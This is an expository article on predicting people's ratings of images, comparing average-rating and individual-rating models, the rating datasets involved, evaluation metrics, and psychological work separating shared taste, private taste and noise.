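# Predicting individual taste and shared taste in images

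## Predicting the average rating and predicting one person's rating

Image aesthetic assessment is the branch of computer vision that tries to predict how much people will like the look of an image. Search engines can use these predictions to put attractive photographs first, and photo software can use them to pick the best shots from an album. Deng, Loy and Tang (2016), in *Image Aesthetic Assessment*, trace the field back to programs that used rules about lighting, contrast and composition to separate professional photographs from snapshots. Later programs learned from people's ratings instead, and researchers have also collected ratings of paintings, fashion photographs and landscape videos.

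People often disagree about the same picture. *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph that three people scored 4, 3.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A program could predict the average score people will give the photograph, which for these three is about 3.3, or the score one particular person will give it. A program that outputs 3.3 gets the average right but misses the three individual scores by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 points.

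Generic image aesthetic assessment (GIAA) means predicting the average rating a group of people gives an image, and personalised assessment (PIAA) means predicting one particular person's rating. Generic assessment is the older task, and programs do much better at it.

People largely agree about some images. *Personalized Image Aesthetics*, a 2017 paper by Ren, Shen and colleagues, shows three photographs with the scores five people gave each. The five roughly agree about one photograph and differ widely on the other two. The paper also introduced the first dataset designed for personalised assessment. Ren, Shen and colleagues argued that a person's departures from the average depend on the image's content and composition, so a program could learn them. That can only be partly true, since any single rating mixes shared taste, private taste and noise, and nobody can predict the noise.

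In this work, "aesthetic" refers to what people report when asked to rate an image, and a high score doesn't establish artistic worth. The question people are asked varies. Yang and colleagues asked for an overall aesthetic score and, separately, for agreement with the statement "I like the content of this photo". Voters in an online photography contest answer a different question, because each contest has a theme and an entry can lose points for ignoring it.

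### Where the ratings come from

A dataset is like a large, mostly empty grid, with a row for each person, a column for each image and a number wherever that person rated that image. Researchers working on generic assessment average each column, so they don't need to know who gave which rating. Personalised assessment uses the rows, so the dataset must record which ratings came from the same person.

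AVA (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012), the dataset that did most for generic assessment, contains about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where amateurs and professionals enter themed contests and vote on each other's entries from 1 to 10. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, 210 on average, which is far more than any later dataset offers. But AVA gives only the number of voters who chose each score. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" had a mean of 5.46 and a variance of 5.27, a very wide spread on a ten-point scale. The comments suggest that many voters found the picture funny while others may have found it rude. Because AVA doesn't link each person's votes across photographs, researchers can't use it to check whether the people who gave this picture low scores also give low scores to other humorous pictures.

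Murray and colleagues themselves warned that without knowing the context of a judgement, it is hard to understand what a program trained on contest votes is modelling. Several of the lowest-scoring contests had themes such as "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain", which suggests that a gloomy subject lowers the score however good the photograph is.

Datasets that record each person's ratings mostly come from paid raters. Kong, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation*, built AADB by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to score photographs in batches of ten. Five workers scored each photograph, and each worker had an anonymous code. Ren and colleagues did much the same on a larger scale for FLICKR-AES. For PARA, Yang and colleagues had 438 people rate photographs in sessions, and repeated five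 photographs in each session to check the raters' consistency. For *LAPIS*, Maerten, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 552 people online to rate paintings in blocks of about 250, using a slider from 0 to 100, and removed five of the raters for repeating the same answer too often. Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026), in *XPASS-VIS*, asked each rater for about 15 hours of work across artworks, fashion photographs and one-minute video clips of landscapes, to test whether a person's taste carries over from one kind of image to another.

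The EVA dataset contains new ratings, from 0 to 10, of 4,070 photographs from AVA, and records each rater's identity and background. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad, 2026) counts about 137,000 of these ratings, or 34 per photograph.

| Dataset | Kind of image | Images | Raters | Ratings per image | Ratings per person (mean) | Raters identified | Raters described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
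| AVA | contest photographs | about 255,000 | not recorded | 210 | not recorded | no | no |
| AADB | photographs | 10,000 | 190 | 5 | about 263 | yes | no |
| FLICKR-AES | photographs | 40,000 | 210 | 5 | about 952 | yes | no |
| EVA | photographs from AVA | 4,070 | – | 34 | – | yes | yes |
| PARA | photographs | 31,220 | 438 | 26 | about 1,843 | yes | yes |
| LAPIS | artworks, mostly paintings | 11,723 | 547 | 24 | about 514 | yes | yes |
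| XPASS-Vis | artworks, fashion photographs, landscape clips | 6,526 | 129 | 13 | about 681 | yes | yes |

"Described" means that the dataset includes a profile of each rater, with details such as age, gender and education. In PARA, LAPIS and XPASS-Vis, the profile also covers personality or interest in art. Profiles don't include the person's ratings.

In some of these datasets, many people rated far fewer photographs than the mean in the ratings-per-person column. In AADB, only 65 of the 190 workers scored more than 100 photographs, and only 42 scored more than 200. In FLICKR-AES, Ren and colleagues set aside 37 workers for testing, each of whom had scored between 105 and 171 photographs, far below the mean of 952. They also made sure that the test workers and the training workers had no photographs in common, because they had in mind a user sorting a private album that no one else has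 rated. Rating a few dozen photographs would be a lot to ask of such a user.

### Spearman correlation and mean absolute error

For years, researchers tested generic models by labeling AVA photographs good if their mean score was above 5 and bad if it was below, then counting how often a model predicted the right label. But most AVA photographs score above 5. Deng and colleagues put the ratio of good to bad at about 12 to 5, so a program that calls every photograph good would be right about 71% of the time.

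Two other measures do most of the work in the research on individual taste. Spearman rank correlation (SROCC or SRCC in many papers) asks whether the program puts images in the right order. Sort the images by their true ratings and number them, sort them again by the predicted ratings and number them again, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two positions of image $i$. With $N$ images,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{N^3 - N}.$$

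The result is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. (The formula is exact only without ties. When two images tie, each takes the mean of the positions they share, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions.)

Mean absolute error is simpler. It is the average distance between each prediction and the true rating, whether the prediction is too high or too low.

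Here is an invented example with one person, five photographs and two models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Spearman | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's rating | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | | |
| Model A | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Model B | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Model A swaps photos 1 and 2 and gets the rest in order. Each swapped photo is one position out, so the squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Its errors are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.58. Model B makes two such swaps, so its squared differences add up to 4 and its correlation falls to 0.8, but its predicted ratings are closer to the person's, and its average error is only 0.40. Model A would be better for ranking an album, and model B for predicting the score the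 person will give.

The two measures also treat strict and generous raters differently. Adding a full point to every prediction leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged but usually changes the mean absolute error. Most researchers have tested personalised models by comparing the model's ranking of images with one person's ranking at a time. Maerten and colleagues instead scored their models on the whole test set, pooling all the raters. A model then scores higher if it has learned that one rater scores everything high and another scores everything low (the rater offset), even if it has learned nothing about which images either of them prefers.

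Mean absolute error has the drawback of depending on the rating scale. An error of 0.5 is large on PARA's scale and negligible on LAPIS's 0-to-100 slider. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad get round this by rescaling all ratings to run from 0 to 1, so that an error of 0.1 means 0.4 points on PARA, one point on EVA and ten points on LAPIS.

### NIMA, a model of the average

NIMA (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017), developed at Google, is a good example of a generic model. It is old, but many personalised models still start from it. Talebi and Milanfar began with existing image networks designed to recognise objects and already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last layer of such a network outputs a probability for each kind of object. They replaced it with a layer of ten outputs, one for each score from 1 to 10, followed by a step that makes the outputs sum to 1. Then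 they trained the whole network on AVA, keeping a fifth of the photographs for testing.

NIMA predicts the share of people who will give an image each score. Multiplying each score by its predicted share and adding the results gives the predicted mean.

The training also had to take account of the fact that scores come in order. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for recognising objects, ignores order, which is sensible when the choices are "cat" and "teapot". Talebi and Milanfar used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the predicted votes along the scale to turn them into the real ones:

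$$\mathrm{EMD} = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left|F(k) - \hat F(k)\right|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of real votes at score $k$ or below and $\hat F(k)$ is the predicted share. Suppose every voter gives a photograph 6. A network that bets everything on 7 gets a distance of 0.32, and one that bets everything on 10 gets 0.63. Cross-entropy would punish both bets equally.

The best version of NIMA reached a Spearman correlation of 0.612 with the mean scores of AVA's test photographs, compared with 0.558 for the earlier network by Kong and colleagues. It was far worse at predicting how much voters would disagree, reaching only 0.218 for the standard deviation of their votes. Even a perfect forecast of the distribution of votes would not be enough to predict one person's rating, because knowing that a tenth of viewers will hate a photograph does not help identify which viewers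 will.

Knowing who gave each rating can help even when the goal is to predict only the average. Kong and colleagues trained their network partly on pairs of photographs, penalising it when it ranked a pair in the wrong order. When they chose pairs by comparing average scores across raters, the network reached 0.631 on AADB's test photographs. It reached 0.645 when the same person had rated both photographs in a pair, and 0.652 with a mixture of the two kinds of pair. Their explanation is that one person's judgements of two photographs are more consistent with each other than judgements by different people. The gain is small, but it did not come from using more pairs, since raising the number from 2 million to 5 million made almost no difference. They could not test this on AVA because it lacks rater identities.

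Kong and colleagues also tested how well their full network transfers between datasets. The correlation was 0.678 when they trained and tested it on AADB, 0.157 when they trained on AADB and tested on AVA, and 0.319 in the other direction. They suggest that the two crowds have different tastes and that the photographs look different, since AVA has many heavily edited contest entries and AADB has more everyday pictures. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A generic model predicts what a particular crowd likes on average in a particular kind of picture, and it predicts less well when either the crowd or the kind of picture changes.

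Researchers have continued to work on predicting average ratings. *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026), for example, trains a model to recognise concepts that a person can name, such as good lighting in a photograph or the style of a painting, and then predicts the score from those. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches to Computational Image Aesthetics*, report that NIMA is the generic model that personalised models most often build on. The usual method is to train a network on average ratings and then adjust it with a small number of ratings from one person.

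## Shared taste, private taste and noise

Psychologists who study taste split each rating into parts and measure how much each part varies. If person $p$ rates image $i$ on occasion $k$, the rating is

$$r_{pik} = \mu + o_p + s_i + t_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pik}.$$

The overall mean $\mu$ is the average of everyone's ratings of every image. The rater offset $o_p$ is how far person $p$'s average lies above or below $\mu$. The image effect $s_i$ is how far image $i$'s average lies above or below $\mu$, and shared taste consists of the differences between image effects. The rater-by-image effect $t_{pi}$ is private taste, the amount by which person $p$ reliably rates image $i$ higher or lower than $\mu + o_p + s_i$. The noise $\varepsilon_{pik}$ is the part of a rating that changes when the same person rates the same image again.

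Offset is easy to confuse with private taste. Hönekopp's *Once More* (2006) gives an example in which two imaginary raters, Anne and Jessica, rate portraits of Peter, Paul and Mary several times. Each rater gives a portrait the same score every time, so there is no noise.

| | Peter | Paul | Mary | Rater offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Anne's rating | 3 | 4 | 7 | +0.67 |
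| Jessica's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Anne's private taste | −0.67 | −0.67 | +1.33 | |
| Jessica's private taste | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Jessica rates every face two points below its average, so her offset fully explains her ratings and she has no private taste. Anne likes Mary more than other people do. Her three ratings average 4.67 against an overall mean of 4, so her offset is +0.67. Adding that to each face's average gives predicted ratings of 3.67, 4.67 and 5.67. Her private taste is the difference between her actual ratings and these predictions.

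Anne's figure for Peter is negative even though she gave him exactly the average score. Her high score for Mary raised her own mean, so an average score is low by her standards. With hundreds of images, one high score would barely move her mean, and this effect would almost vanish.

This calculation of private taste also includes differences that most people wouldn't call private taste. Suppose a third person gave the faces 2, 4 and 6. This person ranks them in the same order as everyone else and has no offset, but uses more of the scale. The departures from the average are −1, 0 and +1, which all count toward the rater-by-image effect.

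The usual measure of each part's size is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sigma_o^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

Here $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance of the offsets, $\sigma_s^2$ of shared taste, $\sigma_t^2$ of private taste and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ of the noise. Researchers usually report each as a percentage of the total variance.

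### Why one rating per person and image is not enough

Suppose Anne rates each face only once and gives Mary a 7. Anne's offset and Mary's average explain 5.67 of it. The remaining 1.33 could come from a lasting preference for Mary's face, a good mood or a misclick. With one rating, a researcher sees only the sum $t_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pik}$.

An example shows how much this hides. Suppose that shared taste, private taste and noise each have a variance of 1 and that nobody has an offset. We can compare this equal-variance crowd with two others whose shared taste also has a variance of 1.

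| Crowd | Shared taste | Private taste | Noise | Correlation between two people | Correlation between one person's two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| No private taste | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No noise | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A researcher who collected one rating per person and image would find the same total variance and the same agreement between people in all three crowds. But in the crowd without private taste, no program could predict ratings better than one that used the average rating of each image. In the crowd without noise, a program could in principle predict every rating exactly, and one that used only the averages would leave two thirds of the variance unexplained.

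Only the last column separates them, and it takes repeated ratings to fill it in. Write $d_1 = t + \varepsilon_1$ and $d_2 = t + \varepsilon_2$ for what is left of a person's two ratings of an image after removing offset and image effect. Private taste is the same both times, so it cancels in the difference:

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[(d_1 - d_2)^2\right], \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \mathrm{E}\!\left[d_1 d_2\right],$$

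where $\mathrm{E}$ means the average over all people and images. One repeat of a single image says little about Anne and Mary. Averaged over thousands of repeats, it gives a good estimate of how much of the crowd's disagreement is stable.

The method assumes that people judge the image afresh the second time. If they remember their first rating and repeat it, the method will underestimate noise and overestimate private taste. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimates that memory has only a small effect on repeated ratings of beauty.

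Most large datasets for image aesthetics contain few or no repeat ratings, so researchers can only report private taste and noise combined. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) calculated this combined share of the variance for several public datasets. It is 46% for the photographs in AADB, 49% for those in EVA, 62% for the artworks in LAPIS, and 47% for a set of 102 faces that about 2,500 people rated for attractiveness. These figures are upper limits on private taste.

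How far the true value falls below the limit can vary a lot, even for one kind of image. In a dataset of 5,500 faces, seven of the 60 raters rated all the faces twice. The remainders of their two ratings correlated at only 0.12, so nearly nine tenths of the remainder was noise. In Hönekopp's first experiment, also on facial attractiveness, private taste made up about 64% of the remainder. Higashi attributes the low correlation to the coarse scale, which allowed only whole numbers from 1 to 5. The scale can't be the full explanation, since Hönekopp's raters had only seven points to choose from. The raters may also have become careless while rating so many faces.

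Single ratings can still show that some private taste exists. Higashi divided the raters of the 102 faces into two halves and found nearly the same main patterns in each half's remainders, which pure noise wouldn't produce. The result doesn't show how much private taste there is, because one person's liking for one particular face would leave no pattern for the other half to repeat.

### The intraclass correlation

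The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single ratings that is due to the images:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation is also the expected correlation between two raters. When two people rate the same image, the image effect is the only varying part their ratings share, so the covariance of the ratings is $\sigma_s^2$. Dividing by the total variance gives their correlation, which is 1/3 for the equal-variance crowd.

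Researchers often compute agreement by correlating two people's ratings across a set of images and averaging over all pairs of people. A correlation ignores offsets, so $\sigma_o^2$ drops out of the denominator and the result is a little higher. In Hönekopp's first experiment, shared taste accounts for 34% of the variance with offsets included and 40% without them. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.40 in one session and 0.39 in the other, which matches the figure without offsets.

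Terminology varies between papers. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* gives a separate "intraclass correlation" for the images, the raters, the rater-by-image effect and the residual, and the four add up to 1.

The correlation between two raters is already the share of variance due to the images, but people also sometimes square it and call the result the amount of variance the raters share. Hönekopp does this when he turns the typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 from earlier research on faces into a shared variance of 9% to 25%. The square measures how well one person's single rating predicts another's, and it is lower than the correlation because both ratings contain private taste and noise. In the equal-variance crowd, the squared correlation is 0.11, although a third of the variance is shared taste by construction.

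### Hönekopp's two beholder indices

Hönekopp argued that the average ratings of two groups can match closely even when individuals agree very weakly, because averaging cancels most of their private taste and noise. For decades, researchers on facial attractiveness had cited such matches as evidence that people largely agree about who is attractive. Moderate agreement between individuals doesn't settle how much of their taste is shared either. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, and each person's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with their own earlier ratings, then everything stable in the ratings is shared.

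He proposed an index, the beholder index, that leaves noise out and asks how much of the stable variance is private. It has two versions:

$$bi_1 = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_s^2}, \qquad bi_2 = \frac{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_o^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_o^2 + \sigma_s^2}.$$

The indices $bi_1$ and $bi_2$ differ in how they treat people like Jessica. If she gives low ratings only because she uses the scale differently, her offset doesn't reflect her taste, and $bi_1$ is the right index. But she may find all three faces less attractive. In Hönekopp's example, Anne might go on a date with Paul while Jessica would rather stay in with a book. Her offset is then a real difference in liking, and $bi_2$ counts it as private. On both indices, 0 means that all stable variance is shared and 1 means that all of it is private. The equal-variance crowd scores 0.5 on both because it has no offsets.

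Hönekopp ran three experiments in which people rated portraits from 1 to 7 and rated them again a week later. In the first, about thirty White adults in Germany rated 77 White faces. For the second, he wanted as much variety as possible, so he showed 60 Asian, Black and White faces to 31 Asian, Black and White raters. In the third, 50 women and 50 men at a German university rated 54 White faces.

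| Share of the variance | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 34.0% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| Private taste | 32.7% | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| Rater offset | 12.6% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| $bi_1$ | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| $bi_2$ | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The remaining few percent come almost entirely from people who rated everything slightly higher or lower in one session than in the other. Private taste and shared taste weigh about equally in all three experiments, on every index. Noise is smaller than either, so these ratings are less noisy than those of the equal-variance crowd.

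The private half is large enough to produce big disagreements. Hönekopp averaged each person's two ratings of each face and used the averages to rank the faces for that person. In the second experiment, the face with the highest average rating across people ranked first for at least one person and 30th out of 60 for another.

To find out which index is better, Hönekopp also timed how long people in the third experiment looked at each face. They looked longer at faces they rated as attractive. If offsets only reflect how people use the scale, generous and strict raters should look for equally long. But generous raters looked somewhat longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31 depending on the sex of the rater and of the faces. Hönekopp concludes that offsets partly reflect real differences in liking and that $bi_1$ therefore understates the role of private taste. The correlations are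 weak, though, and slow, careful people might happen to rate generously.

The distinction matters little for a program that only has to pick out someone's favourite photographs, because an offset leaves their order unchanged.

### Faces, abstract art, landscapes and buildings

Faces could easily be a special case, since everyone has a lifetime's practice at judging them. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) repeated Hönekopp's procedure with 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces. The 95 raters were women, mostly psychology students in Vienna with little knowledge of art, and they rated the pictures twice, a week apart. The researchers asked about half of them to rate by their own taste and the others to ignore it and rate how much people in general would like each picture.

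| Share of the variance | Shared taste | Private taste | Rater offset | Noise | $bi_1$ | $bi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, own taste | 44.7% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Faces, others' taste | 50.7% | 19.2% | 6.1% | 19.6% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abstract art, own taste | 15.9% | 46.5% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Abstract art, others' taste | 17.9% | 38.2% | 10.8% | 31.1% | 0.68 | 0.73 |

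In the group that rated by personal taste, private taste made up about three quarters of the stable variance for abstract art and a bit over a third for faces. (Leder and colleagues at one point describe the three quarters as a share of the total variance, but private taste is 46.5% of the total.) The figure for faces is close to the 0.37 that Hönekopp found when women rated men. Two women's ratings correlated at about 0.2 for the paintings and about 0.5 for the faces. Noisier ratings of art explain at most a small part of this difference, because noise is only slightly larger for art, while private taste is about twice as large in absolute terms and shared taste is less than half as large.

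The women who rated by other people's taste were all trying to estimate the same thing. They did this well for faces, where their average rating of each face correlated at 0.98 with the average from the women who gave their own opinion. For paintings the correlation was 0.64, and the women disagreed about what the public likes. For this group, the 38.2% in the private-taste column reflects stable personal beliefs about other people's taste, and it is twice as large as the part on which the women agreed. Leder and colleagues suggest two explanations. There may be very little shared taste in abstract art to know about, or people without training may not know what there is. They propose testing experts, which would help to tell the two apart.

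The women also believed that other people would like the images more than they did themselves. On the seven-point scale, the paintings averaged 3.89 among women rating for others and 3.18 among women rating for themselves, and the gap for faces was similar.

If a dataset's instructions ask raters to give a photograph an "aesthetic score", it is unclear whether they should report how much they like it or the score they think it deserves in general. If some raters do the second, their scores will agree more than their tastes do, at least for kinds of images where people know what others like.

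The study covers only women and only one kind of art, and Leder and colleagues could not test whether the differences between the indices are statistically significant. The gap between 0.74 and 0.36 is probably real, because it is large and fits other research. The changes of 0.06 and 0.09 that came with the instruction to rate for others are less certain.

People's taste in landscapes and buildings is less widely shared than their taste in faces, but more widely shared than their taste in abstract art. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces, natural landscapes, the outsides of buildings, interiors and artworks. People rated how pleasing each image was. In another task, described in *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), they could press keys rapidly to keep an image on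 the screen for longer, which measured how much they wanted to see it. In both tasks, shared taste was strongest for faces, weaker for landscapes, and very weak for architecture and art. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives the agreement between observers as 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art.

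Different people rated the different kinds of image in that experiment, so the differences might have come from the people. Vessel and colleagues therefore had the same people rate both landscapes and the outsides of buildings in a second experiment. The raters agreed with each other more about the landscapes. Shared taste accounted for about a third of the variance for landscapes and a fifth for buildings, according to *Beautiful secrets* (2022), a paper on using people's image preferences in place of passwords. People's own ratings were equally consistent for both, so noise can't explain the lower agreement about buildings.

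The gap was much smaller than in the first experiment, where agreement on landscapes was more than double the agreement on architecture. I trust the order more than the exact percentages.

Vessel and colleagues think that people agree about natural things because judging them has practical consequences. Choosing a partner or a place to live matters to everyone in similar ways, while few people have to act on their opinion of a façade. The experiments didn't test this explanation. In an earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin, people agreed much more about real-world scenes (average correlation 0.46) than about abstract images (0.20). *Beautiful secrets* reports that when the researchers made it hard for people to use the meaning of the pictures, agreement about real scenes fell to roughly the level of the abstract images. This suggests that a good part of shared taste in photographs is agreement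 about the things they show.

### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

The same analysis works for judgements unrelated to liking. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) used six such judgements, choosing some that should produce high agreement and others that should produce almost none. Sixty students, ten for each trait, rated 200 photographs of famous and unknown people. They then rated them all again in the same session, without having known there would be a second round.

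When students rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, two students' ratings correlated at 0.79 on average, and a student's first and second ratings at 0.87. People agreed with each other nearly as much as they agreed with themselves, which leaves little room for private taste. For how dominant a face looked, the correlation was 0.37 between students and 0.62 within one student. Each student had fairly steady opinions about who looks dominant, but these opinions differed from student to student, so the low agreement between students doesn't mean the ratings were mostly guesswork.

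The beholder index shows the same pattern for unfamiliar faces. The shared part of the stable variance was about 80% for gender and age, 69% for attractiveness, 59% for trustworthiness and 45% for dominance. It was 18% for how much the face looked like the rater's own mother or father. The student raters had different parents, so this low figure is a good sign that the index measures what it should.

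Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 would give a shared part of about 60% for dominance, well above the index's 45%. One likely reason is that the index counts a rater's wider use of the scale as private taste, while a correlation doesn't. With only ten raters per trait, chance may also play a part. Dominance ratings were more shared than trustworthiness ratings for familiar faces, but less shared for unfamiliar ones.

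### The size of shared taste depends on the sample

The variance of the image effects depends on which images the researcher picked, so these results shouldn't be read as facts about faces or art in general. Hönekopp showed how strong this effect is by splitting the faces in each of his experiments into two sets. One contained the middle half, whose average ratings were close together, and the other contained the top and bottom quarters.

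| Faces | Variance of shared taste | Variance of private taste | $bi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The raters and their opinions were the same in both sets, and private taste hardly changed. Shared taste grew almost tenfold because the faces in the second set differed more in their average attractiveness ratings. A researcher could get an index close to 1 by comparing two film stars whom everyone finds good-looking.

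A generic model, which predicts the average rating, may do well on a dataset with a wide range of quality but be of little use once someone has thrown out the bad pictures. The average rating helps a lot in sorting blurred snapshots from sharp ones. But ten good pictures of the same beach have nearly equal average ratings, so private taste and noise mostly determine which one a person picks.

Estimates of how much people agree about trustworthiness differ widely between studies. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, shared judgement made up 59% of the stable variance for unfamiliar faces. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, had 99 people rate 120 faces and found a shared part of less than 4% for trustworthiness, but about 60% for masculinity and femininity. Albohn and colleagues used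 neutral expressions from a standard research collection, while Kramer and colleagues used web photographs of people aged about 20 to 70, only some of whom were smiling. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* tested this kind of difference directly and reports that more varied face images raise the shared part, as does asking for a yes or no instead of a rating on a scale. The difference in images probably accounts for some of the gap, but the two studies differ in other ways too.

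What counts as a person's private taste also depends on who the other raters are. In Hönekopp's second experiment, people gave slightly higher ratings to faces of their own race, 3.5 on average compared with 3.3. Because the raters came from three groups, this preference counted as private taste. If all the raters had been Black, it would have counted as shared taste. The mixed sample raised $bi_1$ only from 0.49 to 0.56.

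The differences between crowds can be larger for art. The 129 raters of XPASS-Vis, mainly students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 paintings that the LAPIS raters had also rated. Higashi measured how much better a model predicts a person's ratings after seeing 100 of them than a model that treats everyone alike does. The correlation rose by 0.123 for the LAPIS raters and by 0.028 for the XPASS-Vis raters. The LAPIS gain was still 0.093 when Higashi cut that dataset down to the same number of raters and ratings, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Higashi lists culture, recruitment, age and the rating scale as possible causes, but two samples aren't enough to separate them. Noisier ratings would also make the gain smaller, so it is only an indirect measure of private taste.

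### Agreement is not proof of beauty

Shared taste means that people agree. Chamberlain points out that they may agree because of something in the image or because they have had similar experiences. For example, adults tend to prefer symmetrical patterns, and one common explanation is that the visual system processes them more easily. But Chamberlain describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which four-year-olds paid attention to symmetrical patterns without preferring them, so the adults' preference may come from years of seeing symmetrical things.

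Agreement across countries is better evidence than agreement among students at one university, but it could still come from experiences that people everywhere share. *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) found that countries' preferences for colour combinations correlated at 0.84, largely because people in most countries liked bluish ones. Chamberlain discusses a theory that people like blue because it reminds them of clear skies and water. If that is right, people agree about blue because nearly everyone has seen a clear sky. For melodies, the correlation between countries was only 0.25, but agreement within countries was also low, so part of the difference could be noise.

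*Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people describe the effects of artworks, found that people who knew more about art did not agree more with each other. This is only indirect evidence about whether experts agree more on which works are good, because the participants judged qualities such as whether a work seemed warm or cold.

A researcher can check a crowd's guess at the age of a person in a photograph by looking up when that person was born, but there is no such record for checking ratings of beauty.

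## Why an average is easier to predict than one person

Researchers can check a model's predictions only against people's ratings, either one person's or the average of many people's. The same model nearly always scores higher against the average. Most of this gap comes from the arithmetic of averaging, and even a flawless generic model would have it.

### What averaging removes

In the equal-variance crowd, where nobody has an offset, one person's rating of an image has a variance of 3, with 1 each from shared taste, private taste and noise.

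Now suppose $n$ people rate the image and we average their ratings. The image effect $s_i$ is the same for all of them, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Private taste makes some raters like the image more than people usually do and others like it less, and these differences mostly cancel in the mean. Noise cancels in the same way.

Two rules about variances give the amount that survives. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of $n$ people's private tastes has a variance of $n\sigma_t^2$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma_t^2/n$. The variance of the mean rating is

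$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}.$$

With 25 raters this comes to $1 + 2/25 = 1.08$, and shared taste makes up 93% of it.

Suppose a model predicts shared taste $s_i$ perfectly for every image. If the rest of the target is uncorrelated with shared taste, the model's correlation with the target is the standard deviation of shared taste divided by the standard deviation of the target. That correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.08} = 0.96$ for the mean of 25 raters and $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$ for one person's rating, although the model's predictions are the same in both tests.

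A perfect model of one person would predict $s_i + t_{pi}$, which has a variance of 2, and its predictions would correlate $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.82$ with that person's ratings. The correlation would be below 1 only because of noise. The same model would be a bad choice for predicting other people's ratings, because it would add one person's private taste to every prediction.

| Perfect model of | Correlation with the mean of 25 other people | Correlation with one rating by the person |
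|---|---|---|
| shared taste | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| the person | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Group size matters most when the group is small. In this crowd, a perfect model of shared taste would reach 0.85 against the mean of five raters, the number AADB and FLICKR-AES provide for each photograph. It would reach 0.995 against the mean of 210 raters, the typical number of votes in AVA.

Averages are also better to learn from. The PARA training photographs have about 26 ratings each, roughly 660,000 in all, and averaging each photograph's ratings removes most of the noise from the targets. A model of one person has far fewer ratings to learn from, and their noise has not been averaged out.

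### The Spearman-Brown formula

Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 for how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. It works equally well for adding raters. If ICC is the intraclass correlation of a single rating, the reliability of the mean of $n$ ratings is

$$\mathrm{ICC}_n = \frac{n\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (n-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

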